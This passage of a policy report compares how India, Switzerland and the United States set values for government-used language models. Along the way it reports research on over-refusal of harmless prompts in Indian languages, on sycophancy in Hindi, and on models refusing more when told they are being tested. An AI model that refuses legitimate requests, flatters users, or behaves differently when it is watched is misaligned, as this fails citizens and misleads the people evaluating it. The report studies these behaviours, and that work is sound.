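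No model leaned towards India to a statistically significant degree. Sarvam-M's average tilt was −0.22, further towards the United States than that of its Mistral base. Sarvam's training raised the model's raw similarity to Indian opinion from 0.33 to 0.44, but it raised its similarity to American opinion by about the same amount, from 0.43 to 0.55.

The tests of practices gave these results for the same pair:

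| Share of correct answers | Mistral base | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|
| Indian customs | 81% | 79% |
| American customs | 92% | 87% |
| Indian etiquette, only the country named | 61% | 35% |
| American etiquette, only the country named | 56% | 60% |
| Indian etiquette, rule stated in the question | 78% | 64% |
| American etiquette, rule stated in the question | 88% | 77% |

Guessing would score about 33 per cent on etiquette, so Sarvam-M had almost no success with Indian etiquette when the question didn't state the rule. But it also did worse than its base model when the question did state the rule, for both countries. That suggests some of the loss was in general reasoning and had little to do with culture. The test is also small, with only 29 Indian etiquette questions, and repeating each one 30 times doesn't make up for that.

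Prompting hardly helped. Telling the Indian models to answer as an average Indian changed their tilt by about 0.02 on average, and putting everything in Hindi changed it by about 0.06. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. Several Indian developers fine-tuned their models on instructions they had machine-translated from English, and a model can learn Hindi from such text without learning much about Hindi speakers.

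In another experiment, 115 Indians wrote short essays on topics such as their favourite food and festival, most of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. For foods and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose to write about Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. After the researchers told the model that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but it still described them in the style of a tourist brochure.

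### What a national average can mean

These tests treat the average Indian respondent as the target, which is questionable for a government. One poll question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Of the Indian respondents, 53 per cent called it very or somewhat good and 28 per cent called it bad, while most of the rest declined to answer. Sarvam-M put 98 per cent of its probability on "very bad". This is a failure of alignment by the measure above, but few people would want a state-backed model to endorse military rule about half the time because about half of respondents did. The model's answer is also consistent with India's Constitution, which is another source of Indian norms.

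A model that matched a national average could also misrepresent the groups within it. In the Pew Research Center's 2021 survey, 39 per cent of Indian adults said they were vegetarian, but the figure was 92 per cent among Jains and 8 per cent among Muslims. Views vary by region within a faith as well. In the same survey, 83 per cent of Hindus in central India, but only 42 per cent in the south, thought that being Hindu was very important to being truly Indian.

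Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their data treat each country as a single culture, and they call for finer studies within countries. Their results are still good evidence against the common sales pitch that training a model on Indian languages gives it the values of the people who speak them. If such a model is no closer to Indians' values on average than its foreign competitors, its developer can't assume that it has the values of any particular Indian community.

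### Refusals in Indian languages

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) measured how models' safety behaviour varies across twelve South Asian languages. Native speakers translated 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health rumours, 125 of them harmless. Ten models answered the prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. A model's answers to all twelve versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8 per cent of the time.

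That number sounds worse than it is, because even if each version had an independent 84 per cent chance of receiving the usual label, all twelve would match only about 12 per cent of the time. The judge also added errors, since its agreement with human annotators was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Translation may have added a few more, as reviewers replaced 28 of the 720 translated prompts they checked.

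Answers in Hindi and Marathi were more often safe, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers. Over-refusal was highest in a small Mistral model, which refused 61.6 per cent of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

Models can refuse harmful requests either less or more often in other languages than in English. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B refused 75.9 per cent of the harmful requests in English and 59.8 per cent in Tamil. Sarvam-M refused 82.4 per cent in English and 76.9 per cent in Telugu. But Google's Gemma 3 refused 71.9 per cent in English and 93 per cent in Kannada.

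The same researchers then added a note telling the models that the conversation was a safety test. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. Refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages also rose, from 6.9 to 11.3 per cent. A ministry that checks a chatbot with obvious test questions may therefore see a more cautious system than its citizens will use.

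*Inspect India Evals* (2026), published under the name of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, reports that five models refused all 50 harmful requests in a test, both in English and in translation into Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. But the requests concerned serious crimes that are easy to recognise, such as making drugs and exploiting children. The test also included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. In a separate test on identity documents, payments and other digital services, which included legitimate questions, scores ranged from 20 to 100 per cent.

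Models can also be more sycophantic in another language, meaning more likely to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) tested four small models on 50 Hindi prompts each and found them 12 to 16 percentage points more sycophantic in Hindi than in English. The study attributes the gap mainly to cultural adaptation of the prompts and less to Hindi itself. If larger models behave the same way, they would be more likely to agree with a user who assumes in Hindi that one community starts every riot, so an instruction to challenge loaded premises will need separate testing in Hindi.

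### Three causes

The simplest cause is a lack of training data. A model trained on little Odia text may miss a threat or mistake an ordinary sentence for one, so it may refuse too little or too much. More text written by native speakers would help, and speakers of every faith have reason to want it.

Another cause is that developers build many safety filters for English. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 filters on 1,341 texts from Singapore written in Singlish, an English-based creole with Chinese, Malay and Tamil elements. They also tested the filters on Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations of the texts. They scored each filter from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of harmful texts the filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

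| Filter | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 1.0 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 2.3 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 60.5 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 83.3 |

The first three filters are almost useless in Tamil, while the last three work about as well as in Singlish or better, so an agency could close much of the gap by choosing a different product. Indian developers have had similar success with IndicGuard, a filter from Bramhecha and colleagues that scored between about 81 and 86 in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. Adding culturally specific training data did not raise the scores of their single-language versions for Hindi and Bengali, and lowered them by up to about a point, perhaps because the test contained few of the cases that the data was meant for.

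The remaining cause is that speakers of different languages may disagree about what is offensive. In the 1940s, for example, the Tamil social reformer Periyar published a book fiercely attacking the Ramayana, and mockery of the epic's hero, Rama, has been part of Tamil politics ever since. In 1969 the government of Uttar Pradesh, in the Hindi-speaking north, ordered the seizure of the book's English and Hindi editions. The Supreme Court ruled against the state in 1976 because it had not given its grounds for the order. A verse mocking Rama would be familiar in Chennai but might lead to a police case in Lucknow, though many devout Tamils dislike such verses too.

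Studies that translate one set of English prompts count every variation between languages as an inconsistency, so they can't detect when a difference in a model's answers reflects disagreement between speakers of those languages. A researcher could distinguish such disagreement from a failure of the model by showing its Tamil and Hindi answers to speakers of each language, including bilingual people of several faiths. If Tamil speakers reject the Tamil answer, the model has failed them. If each group prefers the answer in its own language, and bilingual readers confirm that the two answers differ in substance, the groups themselves disagree.

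### What translation does to communal terms

India's public services depend heavily on translation. Bhashini, the government's language platform, provides speech recognition and translation in the 22 scheduled languages, and *Inspect India Evals* describes it as the way people who speak neither Hindi nor English reach government services. A chatbot using Bhashini can translate a farmer's question into English, have a model answer it, and translate the answer back. The model then applies the same rules to everyone, but it can't take into account anything the translation left out.

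Chua and colleagues found that most translation systems either tone down toxic language or misunderstand local idioms, so they held workshops in which language professionals agreed on model translations. Filters can also overestimate harm. Singaporeans who say they want to jump onto the metro track are usually just frustrated, but most filters treated the phrase as a sign of suicide.

Terms for communities are especially difficult because their force depends on who says them and where. *Bhaiya* is Hindi for "brother" and a polite way to address a stranger. In Mumbai it is also a contemptuous name for migrants from the north. If a taxi driver complains that an official kept calling him *bhaiya*, the word may be translated into English as "brother", and the complaint will make no sense to the ministry.

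*Kafir* means "unbeliever" in Arabic and can be a serious accusation in a sermon, yet Urdu poets have used it for centuries as a playful name for a cruel beloved. In Latin letters it resembles one of the worst racial slurs in South Africa, so a filter trained on English may block a romanised line of a love poem but accept the same line in Urdu script. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes a similar case in Singapore, where "CECA", the name of a trade agreement with India, became a slur for Indians, although in an Indian trade ministry's files it refers only to the treaty.

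"Chamar" is both the official name of a caste and a common insult. It appears on the certificates that entitle the caste's members to reserved places in education and public jobs, but the Supreme Court held in 2008 that using it to humiliate someone can be a crime. In any language, a filter that blocks the word will also block a Chamar student who uses it to ask about a scholarship.

Translating a historical question can change its correct answer. Hindi has no everyday equivalent of "pogrom". If a translator renders "Was the violence in Gujarat in 2002 a pogrom?" with *danga*, the user is asking whether it was a riot, which hardly anyone denies. If the translator uses *narsanhar*, which can mean "massacre" or "genocide", the user may be asking about something much worse. A careful English answer could become false if it is translated back into Hindi with either word.

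### LionGuard and the definition of hate

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has built its own filters for local speech. For the first version of LionGuard, Foo and Khoo collected 138,000 comments from Reddit and a local forum. They had three language models label the comments in seven categories, and checked the models against 200 comments their team had labelled. They rejected a fourth model, Llama 2, because it labelled almost everything unsafe. They then trained a small classifier, which beat the widely used commercial filters on Singlish.

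*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended the filter to Chinese, Malay and, in part, Tamil. Its six categories are hateful, sexual, self-harm, insults, violence and other misconduct. Some have two levels; for example, a demeaning stereotype counts as "discriminatory" and a call for action against a group counts as "hate speech". Six people and six language models labelled sample texts, and the three models that agreed best with the people then labelled the rest. The team discarded texts on which those three disagreed and kept 26,207. An OpenAI model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small classifier calculates the category scores from those numbers.

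On a benchmark from Singapore's GovTech, the filter LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 in Singlish, between 78 and 88 in Chinese and Malay, and 66.6 in Tamil. On 391 difficult cases written by native speakers, it judged 85.5 per cent correctly in Chinese, 79.5 per cent in Malay and only 40.7 per cent in Tamil. Two thirds of the Tamil cases were unsafe, so flagging every case would have been more accurate. Tamil is one of Singapore's four official languages, yet the training set contained no text wholly in Tamil. A version trained on Singlish alone scored 50.9 on the Tamil benchmark, and adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil text to its training data cut the score to 23.1.

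Singapore's government uses LionGuard 2 in its internal applications, so its definition of hate has official effect. The instructions to the labelling models list eight protected traits. Race, religion, descent and place of birth come from Article 12 of Singapore's Constitution, and age, gender, disability, and marital status and family responsibilities come from national guidelines on fair employment. The instructions explicitly exclude sexuality, so abuse of gay people counts as an insult rather than hate. The first LionGuard treated sexual orientation and caste as grounds of hate. The new list does not name caste either, although "descent" might cover it.

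The engineers published their list, and anyone can check their reasons for it, whereas Sarvam has not published its internal specification. But a constitution's equality clause is written to limit how the state may treat people, not to define hatred between citizens. The same method would give odd results in India, where Article 15 of the Constitution bars the state from discriminating on grounds only of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. Article 15 omits language, which the criminal law on promoting enmity includes. A filter based on Article 15 alone might treat an attack on Muslims as hateful and an attack on Tamil speakers as a mere insult.

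Discarding the texts on which the labelling models disagreed removes mistakes, but it probably also removes many of the cases on which Singaporeans themselves would disagree. The filter is then trained mainly on easy cases, so its decisions on contested ones are guesses.

### One standard or several

A government could apply one standard in every language, or let each language community's assistant follow that community's sense of what is offensive.

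Equal treatment is a reason to apply the same standard in every language. Article 15 does not list language among its prohibited grounds of discrimination, but an assistant that explained a government order fully in Marathi and refused to discuss it in Urdu would be hard to justify under Article 14. Varying standards would also let people get the answer they preferred by switching languages, which would put those who speak only one at a disadvantage.

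The Constitution's language rights require more than identical rules. Article 29 gives any section of citizens with a distinct language, script or culture the right to conserve it. A single standard is compatible with this right only if it is common to all these groups, and one built on examples translated from Hindi, like IndicGuard's, may not be. A filter that blocks old poems because it misreads them also makes a literature harder to conserve.

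Article 350A requires states and local authorities to try to provide adequate facilities for teaching young children from linguistic minorities in their mother tongue. If a state gives primary schools an AI tutor, the tutor should work as well in Santhali as in the state's main language. A tutor that refuses twice as many harmless questions in Santhali is a worse facility for Santhali-speaking children, even if its written rules are the same in both languages. This is an argument for equal error rates across languages, which don't require different norms.

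Article 30 comes closest to supporting variation. It lets religious and linguistic minorities establish and run educational institutions of their choice, and the Supreme Court held in 2002 that minority status is decided state by state, not nationally. Tamil speakers are therefore a minority in Maharashtra. A Tamil school in Mumbai or a church college in Kerala could reasonably give its own assistant stricter or looser rules on religious humour, within the general law. But the right belongs to the people who found and run an institution, so it doesn't authorise a ministry to attribute one set of views to all Tamil speakers.

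The greatest difficulty with varying standards by language is that speakers of one language often follow different faiths, and followers of one faith often speak different languages. In the 2011 census, India had about 172 million Muslims and 51 million people whose mother tongue was Urdu. Even if every Urdu speaker were Muslim, a rule that protected Muslim sensibilities only in Urdu would miss 70 per cent of India's Muslims. In Kerala, where nearly everyone speaks Malayalam, about 55 per cent of people were Hindu, 27 per cent Muslim and 18 per cent Christian. Anyone setting a single standard for Malayalam would have to choose among these groups, and would probably favour the largest.

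Uniformity isn't neutral in itself, and defenders of variation can argue that a single standard for India will also favour the largest group, on a bigger scale. The better remedy is to have speakers of many languages and faiths write the common standard, because letting the majority within each language set the norms for answers in that language would leave local minorities with less protection.

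A government-deployed assistant should refuse the same requests, report the same facts and attribute religious claims in the same way in every language. Wording, examples and the treatment of particular terms should vary, and native speakers should decide them. A Marathi version needs to account for the use of *bhaiya* in Mumbai as a slur for north Indian migrants, and an Urdu version needs to recognise a love poem. An answer about the 2002 Gujarat violence should contain the same rulings, deaths and disagreements whether the user asks in Gujarati, Urdu or Tamil. Where a language has no word for "pogrom", the assistant can use the English word and explain it.

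## Switzerland: a charter drawn from constitutional values

Switzerland has four national languages and no majority church. In September 2025 its public universities released Apertus, a language model they had trained partly on the Swiss AI Charter. They published the charter's eleven articles and said they had drawn them from the country's constitutional values. They also asked residents whether they agreed with the charter, which no Indian developer appears to have done for its own rules.

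### A model from public institutions

ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two federal institutes of technology, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text not in English. The fine-tuning data included about 46,000 examples for Romansh, the smallest national language, with roughly 60,000 speakers. The model comes in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, and anyone can download the model, the training code and the data.

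According to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, the project uses a significant share of the country's public computing resources. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledged that people disagree about this use. Public institutions also wrote the model's behaviour specification, so the state had a much more direct role in setting its rules than in setting Sarvam's. But neither parliament nor the federal government appears to have approved the charter.

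The clearest official use is in Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a translation tool that a local company, Artificialy, built for the canton from the smaller model. It runs in the canton's own data centre, and about 100 employees were to test it first. Swissinfo reported in September 2026 that the migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages.

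This government-deployed model translates papers for officials and does not answer citizens' questions, so most of the charter has little bearing on it. A mistranslated name for a sect or an ethnic group could still matter in a file about someone's right to stay. Liip, a Zurich agency, has tried Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city, but told Swissinfo that it had not yet used the model for clients. Switzerland therefore offers good evidence on how to write a charter and train a model on it, but very little on how citizens fare when a public office uses that model to answer their questions.

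### What the charter contains

The charter is a little over two pages long. Many of its articles would fit in any company's rules: the model should be accurate, refuse harmful requests, avoid posing as a doctor or lawyer, and admit to being an AI. Hernández-Cano and colleagues name the Swiss values of neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity as sources.

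These values are clearest in Article 7, on collective decisions. Under it, the model should look for agreement instead of a winner, inform public debate without replacing it, prefer local solutions, and favour careful steps over abrupt change. When values conflict, the model should, under Article 5, admit the conflict, explain what it gave up and why, and choose the least intrusive option that still achieves what is essential.

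Article 7's preference for local decisions and gradual change is more political than it looks. Swiss men voted against giving women the federal vote in 1959 and accepted it only in 1971. The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept women out of cantonal votes until the Federal Supreme Court overruled it in 1990. Throughout that period, the preference would have been a reason to wait, and an Indian opponent of caste might distrust it for the same reason. Article 3 provides a counterweight by distinguishing the defence of fundamental rights from taking a partisan position, but the charter has no rule for deciding which of the two a particular answer is doing.

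The word "religion" does not appear in any of the charter's eleven articles. The nearest provisions concern respect for different world-views and cultural practices. The Swiss Constitution guarantees freedom of religion and forbids discrimination on grounds of religious conviction. It has also banned the building of minarets since a 2009 referendum, in which 57.5 per cent voted for the ban. The drafters adopted the spirit of the first two rules and left out the third. That was sensible, but they cannot have chosen on the basis of "constitutional values" alone, since all three rules are in the Constitution.

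A user might ask Apertus whether the minaret ban is discrimination. Apertus could answer yes, because the ban applies to the buildings of a single religion. It could instead describe the vote, the supporters' view that minarets are a political symbol, and the opponents' view that the ban singles out Muslims. The charter covers both fundamental rights, which support the direct answer, and neutrality, which supports the balanced one. The answer Apertus gives depends on how its training applied the charter.

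### From eleven articles to a number

The main stage of charter training used only controversial prompts. To find them, the team had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sort an existing collection. It classified a prompt as ordinary if it had one correct answer whatever the reader's politics, and as controversial if the answer depended on ideology. With some additions from other datasets, this gave 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 ordinary ones. The team scored answers to the ordinary prompts with a general-purpose reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, rather than against the charter.

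The sorting was fairly rough, matching 73 per cent of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 per cent of items, so people also find it hard to say what is controversial. "Was the violence in Gujarat in 2002 a pogrom?" could easily be classed as a factual question with one right answer, and the charter would then not be used to score the replies.

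Five models from Meta and Alibaba answered the controversial prompts, sometimes in assumed personas, and an early version of Apertus wrote ten answers to each prompt. Qwen3-32B then judged the answers. It received the whole charter, the question and one answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9 without reasoning first or explaining its rating. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. For example, if the judge gave a 20 per cent probability to 6, 50 per cent to 7 and 30 per cent to 8, the score was 7.1. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them more finely.

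The results feed a training method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, which turns each score into a rank among the model's own answers:

> reward = share of Apertus's own ten answers that scored no higher

Suppose its ten answers about the minaret ban scored 4.2, 4.9, 5.3, 5.6, 6.0, 6.3, 6.6, 7.0, 7.4 and 7.9. If another model's answer scored 6.8, seven of the ten scored no higher, so its reward is 0.7. Training then tries to multiply the probability that Apertus will give that answer by a factor:

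> factor = exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z, where Z = β × (exp(1 ÷ β) − 1)

The number β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour, and Z keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues adjusted β for the length of each answer, which gave an average of about 0.03. At that value, the example works out as follows:

| Judge's score | Own answers scoring no higher | Reward | Target probability, compared with before |
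|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | about 660 times lower |
| 7.5 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 times higher |
| 8.2 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 33 times higher |

Training aims to make only roughly the top tenth of answers more likely, though it usually gets only part of the way there. The reward depends on how an answer ranks against the others, not on whether it meets a minimum standard set by the charter. If all ten of Apertus's answers dodge the question, the one that does so slightly better still earns the full reward.

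The charter also influenced the model in smaller ways. For each ordinary prompt, one candidate answer came from a model that the team had given a persona based on the charter. The fine-tuning data contained 226 questions and answers about the charter, among roughly four million examples, and the recommended system prompt includes a summary of it. A canton that disliked Article 7 could remove most of its influence without permission by replacing that prompt and training the model further.

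### A Chinese judge for a Swiss text

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, argued in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (2026) that depending on foreign AI gives foreign developers control over a model's behaviour, since "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". By this argument, the Swiss team gave up part of that decision when it chose a Chinese model to apply its charter.

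That worry has some basis. In the 2025 test by The Future of Free Speech, a larger Qwen model refused to give arguments only on subjects sensitive in China. A judge model with a similar tendency might mark down a frank answer about Tibet as partisan, though many Swiss readers would see it as a defence of fundamental rights. There is no direct evidence that Qwen3-32B did this.

On most subjects, the judge model's national origin probably matters less. Alibaba publishes the model for others to run, so it took no part in the scoring, and it has no obvious interest in issues such as minarets. An American judge model would also have had its own tendencies, perhaps on free speech or guns.

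A bigger weakness is that the team did little to check the judge's reading of the charter. They had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, then checked whether the judge ranked the versions correctly. This shows that the judge can recognise a bad answer, but not that it would choose between two good answers, such as the two about the minaret ban, as Swiss people would. Qwen3-32B also wrote some of the answers it scored, and language models often rate their own writing highly.

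Someone has to interpret a short text full of general words. Constitutional courts give reasons for their interpretations, but here the interpretation consists of probably more than a million scores without reasons. Having the judge model produce an explanation with each score would have taken more computing and might not have revealed what produced the score, but it would at least have given people something to dispute.

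Comparing the judge with people would be more useful. The team could ask a few hundred residents, from every language region and several faiths, to choose between pairs of answers to disputed questions, and see how often the judge agreed with them. It could also use judge models from several countries and have people examine the cases where the models disagree. Schlag's slides mention a diverse set of open models as judges, which would partly do this, but the 2025 report names only Qwen3-32B as the judge for the charter.

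### What the survey measured

Hernández-Cano and colleagues recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. About 88 per cent passed an attention check. Respondents read the articles one at a time and rated how far chatbots should follow each, on a five-point scale from "always" to "always not" with a neutral midpoint.

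| Article | Agreement, neutral replies left out | Agreement, neutral replies counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | 99.4% | 96.8% |
| 4. Preventing harm | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| 6. Professional boundaries | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| 7. Collective decisions | 94.9% | 87.5% |
| 9. Long-term orientation | 93.6% | 86.0% |

The published agreement rates exclude neutral replies and range from 92.6 to 99.4 per cent across the eleven articles. The report gives their average as 97.3 per cent, but the simple mean of the eleven figures is 96.4. With neutral replies counted, about 91 per cent of answers were favourable.

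The sample size is also unclear. If 88 per cent of 163 people passed the check, each person who passed would account for 0.7 of a percentage point, but the published shares move in steps of about 0.5. Those steps fit about 185 people, and 163 is 88 per cent of 185. So 163 may be the number who passed, and the published shares may include people who failed.

These discrepancies are too small to change the main result that people liked the articles, but it is less clear what they were agreeing to. A supporter and an opponent of the minaret ban could both want chatbots to respect different world-views, each expecting the principle to favour their own side. Each article also combines three to nine clauses, so a respondent who liked consensus but disliked gradual change had to give one answer for both.

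In another task, respondents ranked the articles by importance. Article 2, on verified facts and sound reasoning, came first by a wide margin, and preventing harm and keeping humans in control also ranked high. Respondents therefore cared most about principles that any country might have written. Articles 5 and 7, the most recognisably Swiss article and the one on conflicts between values, were among the lowest.

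A national average is also a poor measure of what minorities think. If the 163 people had matched the population, about thirteen would have had Italian as their main language, one would have spoken Romansh and ten would have been Muslim. If all ten Muslims had rejected an article and everyone else had accepted it, agreement would still have been about 94 per cent.

The respondents also saw a finished text. They could say no to an article, but they could not add a clause on religion or strike out the preference for gradual change. Their approval is useful evidence that many people find the charter acceptable, but they did not write it. By contrast, Anthropic has tried letting members of the public propose and vote on principles for its model Claude. Public approval of the principles also does not guarantee that a model will follow them. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency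 efforts*, reported that Apertus reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems.

### A new name, but no public revision

Version 1.5 of Apertus came out on 24 July 2026. Public AI, a non-profit that runs Apertus for users around the world, reports in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the charter is now called the Apertus Charter and that the new version follows it more closely. The new name suits a model with many users abroad, who have no particular reason to want Swiss values.

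The claim about following the charter more closely may apply mainly to the smaller model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate final stage of charter training that uses a new method, self-distillation policy optimization. Broadly, a model learns from a better-informed version of itself. The 70-billion-parameter model, which Public AI's main chat service uses, was released without this stage, though its earlier preference training may still reflect the charter.

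Xu and colleagues also count "open values" as part of what makes a model fully open, alongside its data and code. They have released the scored answers from their preference training, so outsiders can examine at least some of the judging. This is an advantage over Indus, whose instructions the public knows only through an anonymous blogger.

The charter is public, and in 2025 the team said it planned to refine it through a "democratized process" with other institutions and communities. This does not appear to have happened by late November 2026. The announcements of version 1.5 do not mention a consultation, and Schlag's slides from May describe the charter as "our current view" of how models should behave. According to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), the researchers are getting their first direct feedback from real-world use through Lumo, an assistant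 from the Swiss company Proton that has offered Apertus since September. This feedback can reveal bad answers, but Proton's customers are not representative of the Swiss population.

### Forty citizens in Lausanne

EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, has already helped organise a more representative process. In November 2025 its AI centre and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. From those addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 of these 177 by a lottery weighted to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and political views.

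University graduates made up 44 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire and 49 per cent of the volunteers, but the weighting reduced their share to 37.5 per cent of the final group. The weighting could not correct for the roughly nine in ten people who never replied.

The questionnaire gives mixed guidance on who should write a model's rules. 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42 per cent for the Swiss authorities and 10 per cent for technology companies, which is a reason to prefer a charter from ETH Zurich and EPFL to one from a company. But people can trust a university to build a model carefully without wanting it to decide how the model describes a referendum. When asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31 per cent chose the Swiss government and 27 per cent did not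 know. The assembly proposed a federal AI office.

The assembly's 20 proposals fall under five headings: the role of the state, education, work, traceability and responsible practices. None of the headings covers how a model should answer contested questions, and the organisers do not appear to have asked participants to revise the charter. This was a missed opportunity, since the charter takes a few minutes to read and its drafters had promised only months earlier to open it to the public.

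An Indian version would need a much larger assembly, or several regional ones, with interpreters and reserved places for small communities. The Swiss lottery did not take religion into account, and everyone could deliberate in French. In a group of 40 that matched India's 2011 census, about one member would be Christian and at most one would be Sikh. Even if the seats were divided equally among the 22 scheduled languages, each would have fewer than two.

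## United States: neutrality as a condition of federal purchase

The American federal government buys access to commercial models and has not written a charter for a model of its own. Since 2025 it has made political neutrality a condition of purchase. President Donald Trump set this condition by executive order, which directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress. The officials who apply the order answer to the president, so the policy depends heavily on what they count as neutral.

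### Two principles and an exception

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which Trump signed as Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicates uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it is nonpartisan and does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". DEI, or diversity, equity and inclusion, refers to programmes meant to improve the representation and treatment of groups such as women and ethnic minorities.

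Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. An official can still ask for the best case against nuclear power. The exception for visible judgments encourages disclosure, because vendors can meet it by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results. Apertus's published preference for gradual change might well qualify, but Sarvam's internal specification would not.

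The budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies on 11 December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, known as M-26-04, repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
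- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask a vendor for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. It can ask about changes the vendor made to comply with another government's regulations, so a vendor that changed its model's answers to satisfy an Indian rule might have to tell an American agency.

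Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give their own staff a way to report violations. Their contracts should make the relevant requirements "material", meaning important enough that a vendor can lose its payment or the contract for breaching them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the system. The memorandum exempts national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

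American officials can thus learn much more about a model than the public knows about Indus. But the memorandum does not require agencies to publish the documents they receive. The order also states that it gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so a citizen who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot can complain but cannot use the order to sue.

### The rules in a contract

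The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, contains a clause to insert in contracts. The clause applies where AI is a predominant part of the purchase. For now, it excludes the contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories.

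Under the clause, a model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless the user asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible. For example, a tester might ask for the case for closing coal plants, then the case for keeping them open, and compare the responses for length, tone and refusals. The contractor must repeat its checks at least once a year, unless the department sets another schedule, and give the department a summary on request.

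If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it without charge. For a material failure, the department can send written notice with a deadline for a plan to fix the problem. A contractor that misses the deadline may lose payment, have parts of its system suspended, get a bad performance record or lose the contract.

The Energy clause is stricter than the order in two ways. The order bans developers only from intentionally building in judgments, but the clause also covers unintentionally slanted results. It also has no exception for judgments that the user can readily see, so a vendor could not defend a slanted system prompt by publishing it.

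The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has softened its draft neutrality rule for AI contractors. Will (2026) summarised industry complaints about the drafts in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A trade coalition argued that contractors who only operate someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality", and the data company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. At the end of September GSA issued the softer clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026) explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers, and that the ban on partisan or ideological judgments is gone. GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend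 a model at any time.

The Pentagon followed on 20 October with a memo reminding its buyers that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory. The memo supplies template wording that buyers can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company selling one model to several agencies may therefore have to meet several definitions of neutrality.

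### When the government speaks for itself

The First Amendment's free speech clause generally requires the government to be viewpoint-neutral when it regulates private speech, but not when it speaks for itself. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Shurtleff* (2022) that a government must be able to choose its words when it states an opinion or runs a programme. The Indian Supreme Court ordered an official magazine to print a critic's reply, but American courts would be unlikely to do the same.

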